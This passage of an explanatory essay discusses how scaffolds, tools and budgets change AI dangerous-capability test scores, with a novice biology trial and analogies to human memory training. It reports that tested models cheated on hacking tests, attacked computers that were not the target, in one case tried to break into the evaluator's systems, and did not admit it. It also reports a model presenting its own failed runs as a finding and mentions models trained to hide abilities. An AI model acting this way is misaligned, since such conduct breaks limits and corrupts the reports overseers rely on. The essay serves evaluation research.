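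The difference between the two testers was therefore ten times the difference between the two models. This gap doesn't show which aid was responsible, because the testers may have used different scaffolds, time limits or numbers of attempts. In another case, Google DeepMind recalculated its score on an AI research test to allow for several attempts, and the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

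These cases show that a company's published score could be far too low, but not how large the shortfall usually was, since the critics admitted that they had picked striking examples. Companies also differed in how much they disclosed about their tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of company reports, found that one developer had described the set-up of its hacking tests, including the use of a command line and Python. For another, it lists only threat modelling and how the developer constructed the challenges.

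The Astra card addresses part of the criticism. It gives a threshold based on expert performance for each of the four sets of laboratory questions, and reports scores with and without the correction for refusals. For ExploitBench, it counts everything the model achieved across five attempts. For ExploitGym, it reports how the success rate changed with the number of tokens used, which helps outsiders judge whether a larger budget would have raised it. OpenAI calls the biological design thresholds for its three new tests preliminary, and set them using internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts.

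### Official guidance and law

UK AISI wrote its elicitation checklist to make experiments by its teams comparable. Researchers first choose a baseline and a type of analysis, and run a small pilot study. They check that answers have not leaked into the material used to develop the set-up, and that this material resembles the final test. Then they look for glaring failures and fix them, make sure the model is using its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might improve the result.

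The last instruction has no obvious end point, since someone can always think of another prompt. The institute describes the more creative parts of the checklist as evolving norms, and a working group keeps revising them. UK AISI also sees elicitation as a way to forecast that takes few resources, because what a model can do today with elaborate help may indicate what a later model will do more easily.

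The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, it calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, such as fine-tuning the model and adjusting its computing budget, scaffold and tools. Where the danger is misuse, evaluators must at least match the elicitation that realistic misusers could achieve. They must also match the model's expected use, so a company that plans to sell the model inside a coding agent should test it with equivalent software. The code doesn't set a token budget, so companies have to judge what a realistic misuser could afford.

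California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but lets them choose the tools, scaffolds and budgets. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety frameworks.

### What the audit of academic papers measures

People sometimes cite evidence about academic research to support the claim that AI tests omit aids. Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education or science, and obtained the full text of 4,766. They compared each paper's model with the best one available at the time of the test, using an index that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The median paper's model was 10.85 points behind, about 1.4 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much later Claude Opus 4.5. The median lag was growing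 by about 5.5 points a year.

Those 10.85 points measure the choice of model and not the lack of a scaffold. A paper that gave an old model excellent tools would be just as far behind on this measure. Gringras and Salahshoor divide the wider problem into three parts:

- **Age:** the researchers tested a model that newer ones had overtaken.
- **Tier:** they chose a weaker model when the same company already offered a stronger one. In these cases, the median gap between the two was 12.63 points.
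- **Configuration:** they did not report the reasoning mode, tools, scaffold or other settings.

Only the last part concerns aids, and for that the audit counts what papers disclosed, not how much ability the tests missed. For example, only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test. Yet just over half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the model tested.

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how the effects of missing aids might combine. Based on published experiments, they assume that a model without a scaffold keeps 53% of its performance and one without tools keeps 69%. If the two losses are independent, a model with neither keeps 0.53 × 0.69, or about 37%. They warn that the loss would be smaller if the aids can substitute for one another. The audit did not rerun any of the papers' tests, so it can't show how many conclusions would change.

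Academic publishing delays explain only about a quarter of the gap in the audit. Money is probably another cause, because a leading model at a high reasoning setting can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as a smaller one from the same company. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), a smaller audit of 40 publications, found that the newest model tested was typically about nine months old at publication. It also points out that a 20-day-old benchmark can mislead if nobody reports the scaffold.

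Both audits give good reason to distrust papers' claims that AI can't do something. But they are weak evidence about companies' dangerous-capability tests, because the developer has access to its newest model and does not pay the public price to run it.

### Three ways to allow for missing aids

An evaluator who suspects that a test understates a model's ability can lower the score that triggers action, test again after release, or test the model with the aids that a particular kind of user would have.

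Suppose a developer would hold back any model that solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and expects better aids to add up to 35 percentage points. To leave a safety margin for those aids, it should hold back models that score 15% or more. It will then also restrict a model that scores 16% and could never have reached 50%. The margin is hard to choose because the gain from better aids varies so much. A margin wide enough to cover the re-test of Meta's exercises, where the score rose from 5% to 100%, would have restricted almost every model.

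Barnett and Thiergart question a more basic assumption behind the margin, that warning signs appear well before the dangerous ability does. A better scaffold could bring out both at once, leaving no time to respond.

Companies act before they are certain. Google DeepMind (2025) states that it applies some safeguards before a model reaches its danger thresholds. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It tightened its internal security and paused work that did not meet the new rules, and in September it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

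Strict safeguards can inconvenience users who make harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company made Fable 5's safeguards deliberately strict so that it could release the model quickly. When they trigger, a weaker model answers instead. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that could still be almost 50,000 in a million sessions, some of them over harmless requests.

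**Repeated tests after release.** CSIS recommends that government agencies require regular re-testing of the models they buy, and a new assessment whenever a model's performance changes materially. Re-testing catches improvements in scaffolds that weren't available before release, and it doesn't restrict a model based on a guess. But each round takes staff time and computing power, and users have the model in the meantime. Project Zero took two months to show that Meta's scores were too low. A company can add safeguards to a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded.

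**Aids matched to a specified user.** Evaluators can instead decide who might misuse the model and test it with the aids that person would have. UK AISI considers an attacker's skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, advises companies to write detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the weaknesses they exploit and the stages of the attack. A test of misuse by a lone novice doesn't need 64 subagents, but a test of misuse by a hostile state may need more than any company has tried.

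The best version of this approach tests people as well as models, which makes it slow and expensive. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI made no significant difference to whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. Judging from the written test alone, one would have expected AI to help much more in the laboratory. The trial used models from mid-2025, however, and newer ones may help more.

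The result also applies only to the user the evaluators had in mind. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators can gain an advantage over attackers by fine-tuning the model or using a version without safety training. But someone who steals the model's parameters can do both.

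## When an aided score overstates ability

The laboratory trial with 153 participants is the strongest evidence that test scores can also overstate what people are able to do with a model. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026). That summer, novices who had o3 and other leading models were no more likely to finish the trial's main sequence of tasks than novices who had only the internet.

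### Eight weeks in a laboratory

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Each participant worked independently for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

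Members of the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone had taken four hours of training in how to use such models, and both groups could attempt each task as often as they liked.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did so, and five in the internet group. Both the researchers and a panel of outside forecasters had expected far more:

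| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by biology experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

With only nine successes, the comparison is very imprecise. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting that.

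Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. It suggests that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, though the interval (0.74 to 2.62) still includes no effect. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. AI probably helped people start and make progress, but the evidence that it helped them finish is weak.

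### Why good answers did not lead to finished work

Experts write the questions in biology benchmarks and use the right technical terms. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when the answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues think this explains part of the gap between the models' scores and the trial's result. Some participants also made little use of the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for advice. But on the cell task, people who used the models more did no better than people who used them less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

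Lack of manual skill is not the whole explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks to study a step that people could do entirely on a computer, choosing the right materials from a list. Of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having ordered the right ones, but many of the 56 had also ordered wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four others chose the right materials but the wrong method.

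That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did. Their success rate was 41%, compared with 21% for the original 56. People who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so 41% is probably too high for the group as a whole. But the models had often given bad advice on the kind of problem where text should help most. Their benchmark scores had therefore overstated both the quality of their advice and what novices could do with it.

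Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The older models were also much worse at handling badly written prompts. A new trial could therefore find a larger effect, so the 2025 result gives little reassurance about current models.

The clearest larger effect so far comes from work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI did much better than novices with only the internet. Accuracy was just over 17% with AI and about 5% without it, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper describes the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On one coding task, the average score was 0.78 with AI and 0.17 without it. The exception was a virology test with long written answers, where the AI group scored 0.53 and the comparison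 group 0.58.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, compares the two studies and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That is plausible, but the studies differed in their participants, tasks and grading, so they can't show that the physical work alone explains the difference.

A trial can also understate a model's ability. METR points out that the result depends on the participants' skill at using the model as well as on the model's ability, and that people may need months to learn to use a new model well or to build useful tools around it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

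### Prohibited shortcuts in hacking tests

The novices in the trial had to produce something that worked, but a model can sometimes score on a hacking test without doing the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model the institute examined had tried this in some of its cyber tests without being prompted to. AISI counts an action as cheating if it breaks the rules or goes outside the task's scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. For example, models searched the internet for solutions or attacked computers that were not the target.

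The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models AISI tested tried to cheat, and gives a rate of 14.1% for one of them, GPT-5.4. AISI used a second AI model to find these attempts in the records, and that model may have missed some. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones.

An attempt to cheat inflates a score only if it works and nobody notices. AISI also reviews records by hand, and as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has affected its published results. Without such checks, cheating would distort scores most on the hardest tasks. Suppose a model honestly solves 50 of 100 easy tasks and 2 of 100 hard ones, then gets three more in each set by finding the answers in the test software. Its score rises from 50% to 53% on the easy tasks, which hardly matters, but from 2% to 5% on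 the hard ones, where most of its successes are now false. A developer checking whether a model is close to a danger threshold will usually care most about the hard tasks.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. In AISI's most striking case, a set-up mistake had made the task impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a way around the problem and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems. The attempt failed and set off a security alert. An evaluator could include a few impossible tasks on purpose, since any success on them must be false.

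If a model used a shortcut, counting the run as a failure may understate its ability, because it might have solved the task honestly had the shortcut not been there. It is better to close the shortcut and rerun the task, although that takes time. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and that, in the worst case, it can make results unusable.

### High benchmark scores and rejected work

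A model can also do poor work even when its high benchmark scores are legitimate. Epoch AI tests models on jobs that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Kelly Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. (This is not the Hong who led the laboratory trial.) The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Their index scores were about equal, but Fable averaged 82% on the work tasks and Astra averaged 65%.

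Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI ran an earlier round of 11 tasks in October. The best models met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this still counts as failure, because a manager would have rejected any of the results or sent it back for revision if an employee had handed it in. The models may also have met the easier criteria and missed those that take judgement.

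In one October task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It gave those models too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report would have counted this as a success.

Hong, Burnham and Bye give several reasons why AI models do better on benchmarks than on real work. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, their designers often set the difficulty relative to earlier AI rather than to people, and companies sometimes train models for them. In October, the models did better at well-defined jobs such as coding than at open-ended ones.

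The finding that no model met the standard on any task is narrower than it sounds. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group now partly automates that job. In November, two Claude models also analysed a data centre at the level of a contractor, which is below the employee standard but still useful. Failures are also weaker evidence than successes, because models might have met the standard on some of the other tasks with better instructions or software.

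### Three misleading successes and how to check for them

Aids can mislead an evaluator even when the model breaks no rules.

**The aid contains part of the answer.** A web search may turn up a published solution, or a worked example may be too similar to the test. The wording of a question can also give help that a real user would not have, as when an expert has already picked out the relevant details of a failed experiment, so novices should write the prompts if the concern is misuse by novices. To check whether an aid gives away the answer, an evaluator can provide it but tell the model to answer without working on the problem, as Palisade did when it told an agent to submit flags without solving anything. The evaluator can then repeat the test on new tasks whose solutions have never been online.

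**The aid supplies feedback that real users would not get.** In AISI's budget tests, for example, models did much better on expert exam questions when the software showed them whether each answer was right. To check for this effect, evaluators can rerun the test without that feedback and grade only the model's final answer. They should keep any feedback that a real user would have, such as a hacker's ability to see that an attack has worked.

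The laboratory trial gave both groups help of this sort. The organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and returned some test results within a day. They also split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Someone working alone would not have this help, so even completion rates of 5% to 7% may overstate what a novice could do outside the trial.

**The score counts the best of many attempts.** A model that succeeds on 5% of independent attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. The 64% figure is right for someone who can recognise the success and loses nothing by failing. Someone who can't tell which attempt worked and picks one at random will be right only 5% of the time.

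Failed attempts can also have consequences. Suppose each failed break-in has a 10% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out. The chance of success within 20 attempts falls from 64% to about 33%:

chance of success = 0.05 × (1 − 0.855²⁰) ÷ (1 − 0.855) ≈ 0.33

Here 0.855 is the chance that an attempt fails without anyone noticing (0.95 × 0.90). As a check, the evaluator should report the success rate for a single attempt next to the best-of-many figure, and state who or what picked the winner. The evaluator should also ask how many attempts the real user could make before running out of money or getting caught.

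### Too low for the task and too high for the danger

These errors do not cancel out those from missing aids, because the two affect different steps in the reasoning. A score obtained without aids understates how well the model could do on the test's tasks, but it may still overstate the danger if those tasks are easier than real misuse or leave out the parts where people get stuck.

OpenAI's test of practical biology knowledge shows how a score can understate what a model knows and still overstate what a novice could do with its help. GPT-6 Astra's raw score of 63% was too low because the model refused some questions. The corrected score was 86% to 90%, but a novice's chance of succeeding in a laboratory with Astra's help could be far lower. Better elicitation gives a more accurate estimate of the model's knowledge, but may move the score even further from the novice's chance of success.

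A novice's success in the laboratory is also several steps away from harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a future version of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate is a judgement, but even a doubling of that risk would be very serious.

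METR proposes running trials with people about twice a year and using the results to interpret the cheaper question tests, which companies can repeat for every new model. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a leading set of biology questions. But it took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR's plan works only for models whose safeguards the company can still tighten after release.

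## Where the comparison with trained memory holds and where it fails

SF's first digit-span score and GPT-4 Turbo's first score on Meta's hacking exercises both poorly predicted later scores. But SF spent hundreds of hours learning a skill, while GPT-4 Turbo stayed the same and only the software around it improved. Memory research is therefore a good guide to only some questions about AI tests.

### The cases side by side

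| Case | What stayed fixed | Aid or training | Gain | Time needed | Transfer | Remaining limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SF | The test | Codes and a retrieval structure | 7 to about 80 digits | More than 250 hours | None to letters | Holding more than three or four groups at once |
| Method of loci, long training | The test | A route, images and practice | 26 to 62 of 72 words | Half an hour a day for six weeks | Little in similar studies | Speed, especially for older adults |
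| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflows | The model and the exercises | Room to reason, tools, feedback, 20 attempts | 5% to 100% | None for the model; about a year to build the scaffold | Smaller gain on other memory errors | Deciding where to look in real software |
| Claude Opus 4.6, office tasks | The model and the tasks | Instruction files and a page of rules | 0% to 63% | None beyond reading the files | Unknown for new tasks | More than a third of the tasks |
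| Several models, hacking tasks | The models and the tasks | 50 million tokens instead of 10 million | About 8% more of the tasks | Longer runs, at about $10 each | Almost no gain on medical conversations | Each further gain costs more |
| GPT-5-mini, household jobs | The model and the tasks | A store of earlier attempts | 39 to between 47 and 49 of 50 jobs | 100 earlier attempts | Known only for the same kinds of job | Similar entries that crowd out useful ones |

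The gains can't be ranked because they are measured in digits, words and hacking exercises, which are not comparable units. Some gains also come partly from factors other than the aid, such as familiarity with the test or choosing the best of several attempts.

### What the cases share

Repeating a test reduces the effect of chance, but it can't reveal an ability that the test conditions prevent a person or model from using, so a low score can be stable and still be far below the limit of that ability. BB's 300 attempts at the digit-span test did not show what he or she could do with a method and more time. Similarly, 20 attempts at each exercise with Meta's prompt did not show what GPT-4 Turbo could do with tools.

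Most of the aids also drew on abilities that already existed. SF knew many running times before he thought of using them for digits, and Opus 4.6 could surely write an email before anyone gave it the commands for an imitation Gmail. Both needed an organised way to apply what they knew. However, the word "release" fits Opus 4.6 better than SF, because SF also had to build his retrieval structure over many months.

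Better conditions can widen the gaps between test-takers. In Berlin, training increased younger adults' lead over older adults, and Naptime's tools helped GPT-4 Turbo a great deal but GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly at all.

The same limit can also affect some test-takers much more than others, as the speed of presentation did in Berlin. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a similar effect of token budgets in a joint testing exercise. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, one model hit the token limit in about 81% of its failures and another in 19%. The first model's failures are therefore much weaker evidence of what it can't do.

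### Training changes the learner

A person who has learned the method of loci can take the next test without equipment. The closest counterpart in AI is fine-tuning, because the improvement becomes part of the model.

In the Berlin researchers' terms, a model's gains from clearer instructions or a larger token budget correspond to baseline reserve, which needs only better conditions. Its gains from fine-tuning correspond to developmental reserve, which takes training to bring out. The human gains in the table come mainly from developmental reserve, while none of the AI gains required changing the model. Giving someone 20 seconds per word instead of five would be a better human comparison for a larger token budget.

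In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its parameters and architecture, so they treat a fine-tuned model as a new model. On this view, success after fine-tuning does not directly prove that the original model had the ability, but it is indirect evidence if the fine-tuning took very little computing power compared with the original training. They also suggest using the computing power required as a measure of how hard an ability is to bring out.

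The same reasoning applies to people. If a student recalls more words after a 25-minute lesson, the student probably had most of what they needed before the lesson. It is much harder to argue that SF could, in any useful sense, already recall 80 digits before his training.

### What people gain from a notebook

A tool or a memory store is more like a notebook than a trained memory. Psychologists use "cognitive offloading" to mean physical actions that reduce mental demands, such as writing a shopping list. Morrison and Richmond (2020), in *Offloading items from memory*, found that people did better on a short-term memory task with letters when they could offload the letters. With a pencil, SF could have managed far more than his usual six consonants without any training.

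Burnett and Richmond (2025), in *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance*, combined the results of many such experiments in two analyses. In the first, which compared average scores, offloading helped more when the experimenters required it than when it was optional. The measured benefit was also larger when the same people worked with and without the aid than when researchers compared separate groups.

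A model given a command line may still answer from memory, just as a person allowed to take notes may not write anything down. A test that makes a tool available without requiring its use can therefore understate what the model would do with the tool. This is why UK AISI's elicitation checklist includes confirming that a model is using its tools properly.

Burnett and Richmond's second analysis found that offloading reduced the differences between people's scores, whereas training increased them in the Berlin experiments. The reduction was larger for adults than for children, and larger when people had to offload. It was also larger for tasks that involve remembering to do something later than for those that involve recalling past information. Burnett and Richmond did not register their plans in advance, but they published their data and code.

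The contrast probably arises because a written list replaces remembering, which some people do better than others, whereas the method of loci still depends on how quickly someone can form and retrieve images. Nearly every adult can read a list, but if some people couldn't, a notebook would widen the gap between them and everyone else.

Models differ in whether they can use an aid, as GPT-3.5 Turbo's trouble with tools showed. *Beyond the Model* (2026), a study of software engineering agents, suggests that aids may help models of middling ability most. It compares OpenCode, a more elaborate scaffold, with a very simple one. OpenCode helped DeepSeek-R1 only a little, but it helped DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model, scored almost the same with both scaffolds (34.3 and 33.7). Perhaps R1 was too weak to use the extra help and V4-Pro was strong enough not to need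 it.

This pattern does not always hold. When Starace compared scaffolds on GAIA's harder questions, the strongest Anthropic model had the largest gap, excluding spoiled attempts. *Harness-Bench* (2026) covers ten models, seven scaffolds and 274 tasks, and its result depends on how success is defined. Models with higher average scores varied much less from scaffold to scaffold on one measure (rank correlation −0.73), but there was almost no relationship on another, apparently stricter, measure (+0.16). So an evaluator can't assume that aids will narrow the differences between models, as notebooks do between people, or widen them, as memory training did between age groups.

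Relying on a notebook can also leave people remembering less. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, people copied a pattern of images. Some could look back at it freely, while others had to wait each time. Those who could look freely worked faster and just as accurately, but they remembered slightly less in a surprise memory test. The review *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading* adds that people who unexpectedly lose their notes do worse than people who relied on memory from the start.

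Only part of this drawback applies to a model. An agent that loses its notes halfway through a job may be stuck, like a person who has lost a list. But using a memory store doesn't weaken the model, because its parameters stay the same. If the evaluator removes the store and starts again, the model should do as well as it did before it had one.

### A scaffold can be copied at once

Nobody could transfer SF's skill directly to another person. DD had a proven system to learn from but still needed about 865 sessions of practice. Scaffolds can also take a long time to develop, but once someone publishes one, anyone with access to the model can run it the same day.

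For dangerous abilities, how quickly a gain spreads matters more than how large it is. A memory technique that took everyone hundreds of hours to learn would spread slowly, and most people would give up. An improvement in a scaffold can reach every user of a model at about the same time, including users who don't know how it works. A test that was a fair guide to what most users could do may therefore be badly out of date within days, even though the model has not changed.

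A scaffold built for one model may also work with the next, whereas each new volunteer in a memory study has to learn the method of loci from the beginning. An evaluator can therefore collect aids over several generations of models and try each one on a new model within days.

### Holding information and using it

SF needed a retrieval structure because he could hold only a few groups of digits at once. A model can hold a list of 80 digits, or an entire book, in its context window. When it fails, it is often because it does not use information already in that window. For example, the agents that planned group trips in MemoryArena missed many requirements even with the full history in the prompt.

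The two kinds of failure need different remedies. A reminder at the right moment, a check on the finished work or a stronger model might have fixed the travel plans, but a better memory store would not have. An evaluator guided by the human comparison could wrongly see memory as the obvious thing to improve here.

The contrast is sharpest for SF and weaker for people learning lists of words. The method of loci adds little when people only have to recognise the words, so many of the words must already have been in their memories, and they lacked a cue to recall them. Their position is closer to that of a model that has read an instruction but fails to apply it. Models also reach a limit on how much they can hold when a task exceeds the context window.

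### Whose ability an aided score measures

If a model solves a task only with a debugger, a notebook and a page of advice, it is not obvious that the ability belongs to the model. Philosophers argued over a similar question about people long before AI agents existed.

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) compares two people going to a museum on 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in the notebook he always carries, where he writes down everything he needs to know. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. On their view, a process that would count as thinking if it happened inside the head also counts when part of it happens outside.

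One objection they consider is that real mental abilities are portable, while a notebook can be taken away. They reply that reliability is what matters, and that sleep and drink can cut people off from their own memories. In Otto's case, they identify four features that make the notebook part of his mind:

- He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
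- He trusts what he finds there without further thought.
- The information is there because he accepted it at some time in the past.

They are less sure that the last feature is necessary. Even so, it usefully distinguishes notes that an agent wrote in an earlier session, which have the feature, from a solution that someone else posted online, which does not. A store that the agent seldom searches, or that returns the wrong entries, lacks one of the first two features.

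Adams and Aizawa reject the whole approach in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They joke that, on Clark's view, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is connected to a mathematician. They argue that being connected to a thinker does not make an object part of the thinker, just as nerves drive muscles without being part of them. They add that the words in a notebook, unlike thoughts, have meaning only by social convention. Clark responds in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that a pencil, like a single brain cell, can be part of a larger process that counts as thinking without itself thinking.

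An evaluator can judge how dangerous a model is without settling this dispute, because the model, its tools and its user can do the same things together whether or not the tools belong to the "mind". Where the ability comes from does matter for other decisions, such as whether to restrict the model. Restriction may work if the ability comes mostly from the model, but it will achieve little if the ability comes mostly from a hacking program that anyone can download.

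Harding and Sharadin offer an account designed for models, in which a model has a capability, roughly, if there are conditions under which it reliably succeeds when it tries. They count the prompt and the scaffold among those conditions, so by their account the office test with instruction files revealed an ability that Opus 4.6 already had when it was scoring 0%.

They use "trying" to mean that doing the task is the best explanation of the model's output, which doesn't assume that the model has intentions, and they propose a test for it. Suppose a model answers "57" when someone asks for 23 + 34. If it is adding, the answer should change when 34 becomes 35 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. If the prompt also told the model to answer "57" to every question, the answer would stay at 57 when the numbers changed. The model would be following that instruction, and its correct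 answer would not be evidence that it could add.

On this account, an evaluator should test a model under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs where it was not trying, and check whether it succeeds reliably on the rest under at least one set. Refusals then don't count as inability, nor do any failures where the model underperforms deliberately. *The Elicitation Game* reports that fine-tuning was the most dependable way to recover abilities in experiments with models trained to hide them.

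Harding and Sharadin also argue that, to compare models fairly, evaluators should look for the conditions that suit each model best, because the same prompt or scaffold may hold one model back more than another. OpenAI took a similar position in the dispute over ARC-AGI-3.

One weakness is that "some set of conditions" could include almost anything. If a scaffold sends every sum to a calculator and the model only copies out the result, the answers will change with the numbers and not with the wording. The system therefore passes the test for trying, even though the calculator does the arithmetic. Harding and Sharadin partly address this by saying that a complex enough scaffold creates a new model, and that any part that stays the same in every evaluation may count as part of the model. They don't say precisely when that happens.

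### Keeping the aid and changing the model

A practical way to find out where an ability comes from is to keep the aid, change the model and see whether the gain remains. The Naptime experiment already contains the necessary results. These are the buffer overflow scores for 20 attempts:

| | Meta's prompt | Naptime | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
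| Average | 0.195 | 0.605 | 0.40 |

The tools added 0.80 to GPT-4 Turbo's score and 0.02 to GPT-3.5 Turbo's. They can't have contained the answers, or GPT-3.5 Turbo would have scored well too. But without them, GPT-4 Turbo did no better than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of models and scaffolds on medical tasks, sets out a formal version of this check. It runs every model with every scaffold several times and divides the variation in scores into four parts: the model, the scaffold, the interaction between them, and differences between repeated runs. Leaving out repeated runs, each score is a sum:

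score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction

GPT-4 Turbo's average is 0.20 above the overall average of 0.40, and Naptime's is 0.205 above it. Together these predict a score of 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.205 = 0.805. The actual score was 1.00, so the interaction, the part due to the particular combination of model and set-up, is 0.195. When the effects are squared and summed across all four cells, the model accounts for 33% of the variation, the set-up for 35% and the interaction for 32%.

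*MedicalHarness* adds the interaction to the scaffold's part to get a "harness share", which here would be 67%. Adding it to the model's part would give 65%. These add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be shares of the credit. The interaction depends on both the model and the scaffold, so an evaluator should report it separately.

A gain that persists when the model changes is harder to interpret. Palisade's agent solved 81 tasks with GPT-4o and 71 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The software may account for most of that success, or both models may have been good enough to use it. Testing the software with a much weaker model, or with a program that chooses commands at random, would help to separate these explanations. If either replacement also scores well, the software is probably supplying the answers.

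In wider comparisons, the choice of model usually matters more than the choice of scaffold. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates both effects across many benchmarks, adjusting for benchmark difficulty. The gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds (0.451 versus 0.087 on the score scale). Starace also cites a study of 33 scaffolds by Ndzomga, in which changing the scaffold made scores hard to predict but left the order of the models stable.

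These averages depend on which setups the researchers included. A collection of working scaffolds will show smaller differences than a comparison like the Naptime one, between a working scaffold and no tools. Individual results can also be far from the average. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. On METR's tasks, the same model had done about equally well with Claude Code and with ReAct.

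### The argument from memory to AI

Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, examine a different comparison, between machine learning and the development of medical treatments. They draw on the philosopher Mary Hesse's 1966 work, which separated the properties that two things share from those in which they differ and those that nobody has yet checked. For Hesse, a shared property supports a prediction only if it is causally connected to the outcome in the familiar case. For example, two cars with the same engine probably have similar top speeds, but two cars of the same colour may not.

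The argument from trained memory to AI tests can be set out in the same spirit:

1. Some people recall far more after learning a method than their untrained scores suggest.
2. Their early scores were low partly because they had no organised way to use abilities they already had.
3. A model without tools, notes or suitable software may also have no organised way to use its abilities.
4. Supplying what is missing affects models in much the same way as it affects people.
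5. Therefore, an unaided test can understate what a model is able to do.

The first premise is secure. The second is partly true, since SF and the memory trainees also acquired something new. The third fits some cases very well, such as the office agents that had to guess their commands. The fourth is the weakest, because people change through practice while models usually get outside help, and because people and models often fail for different reasons.

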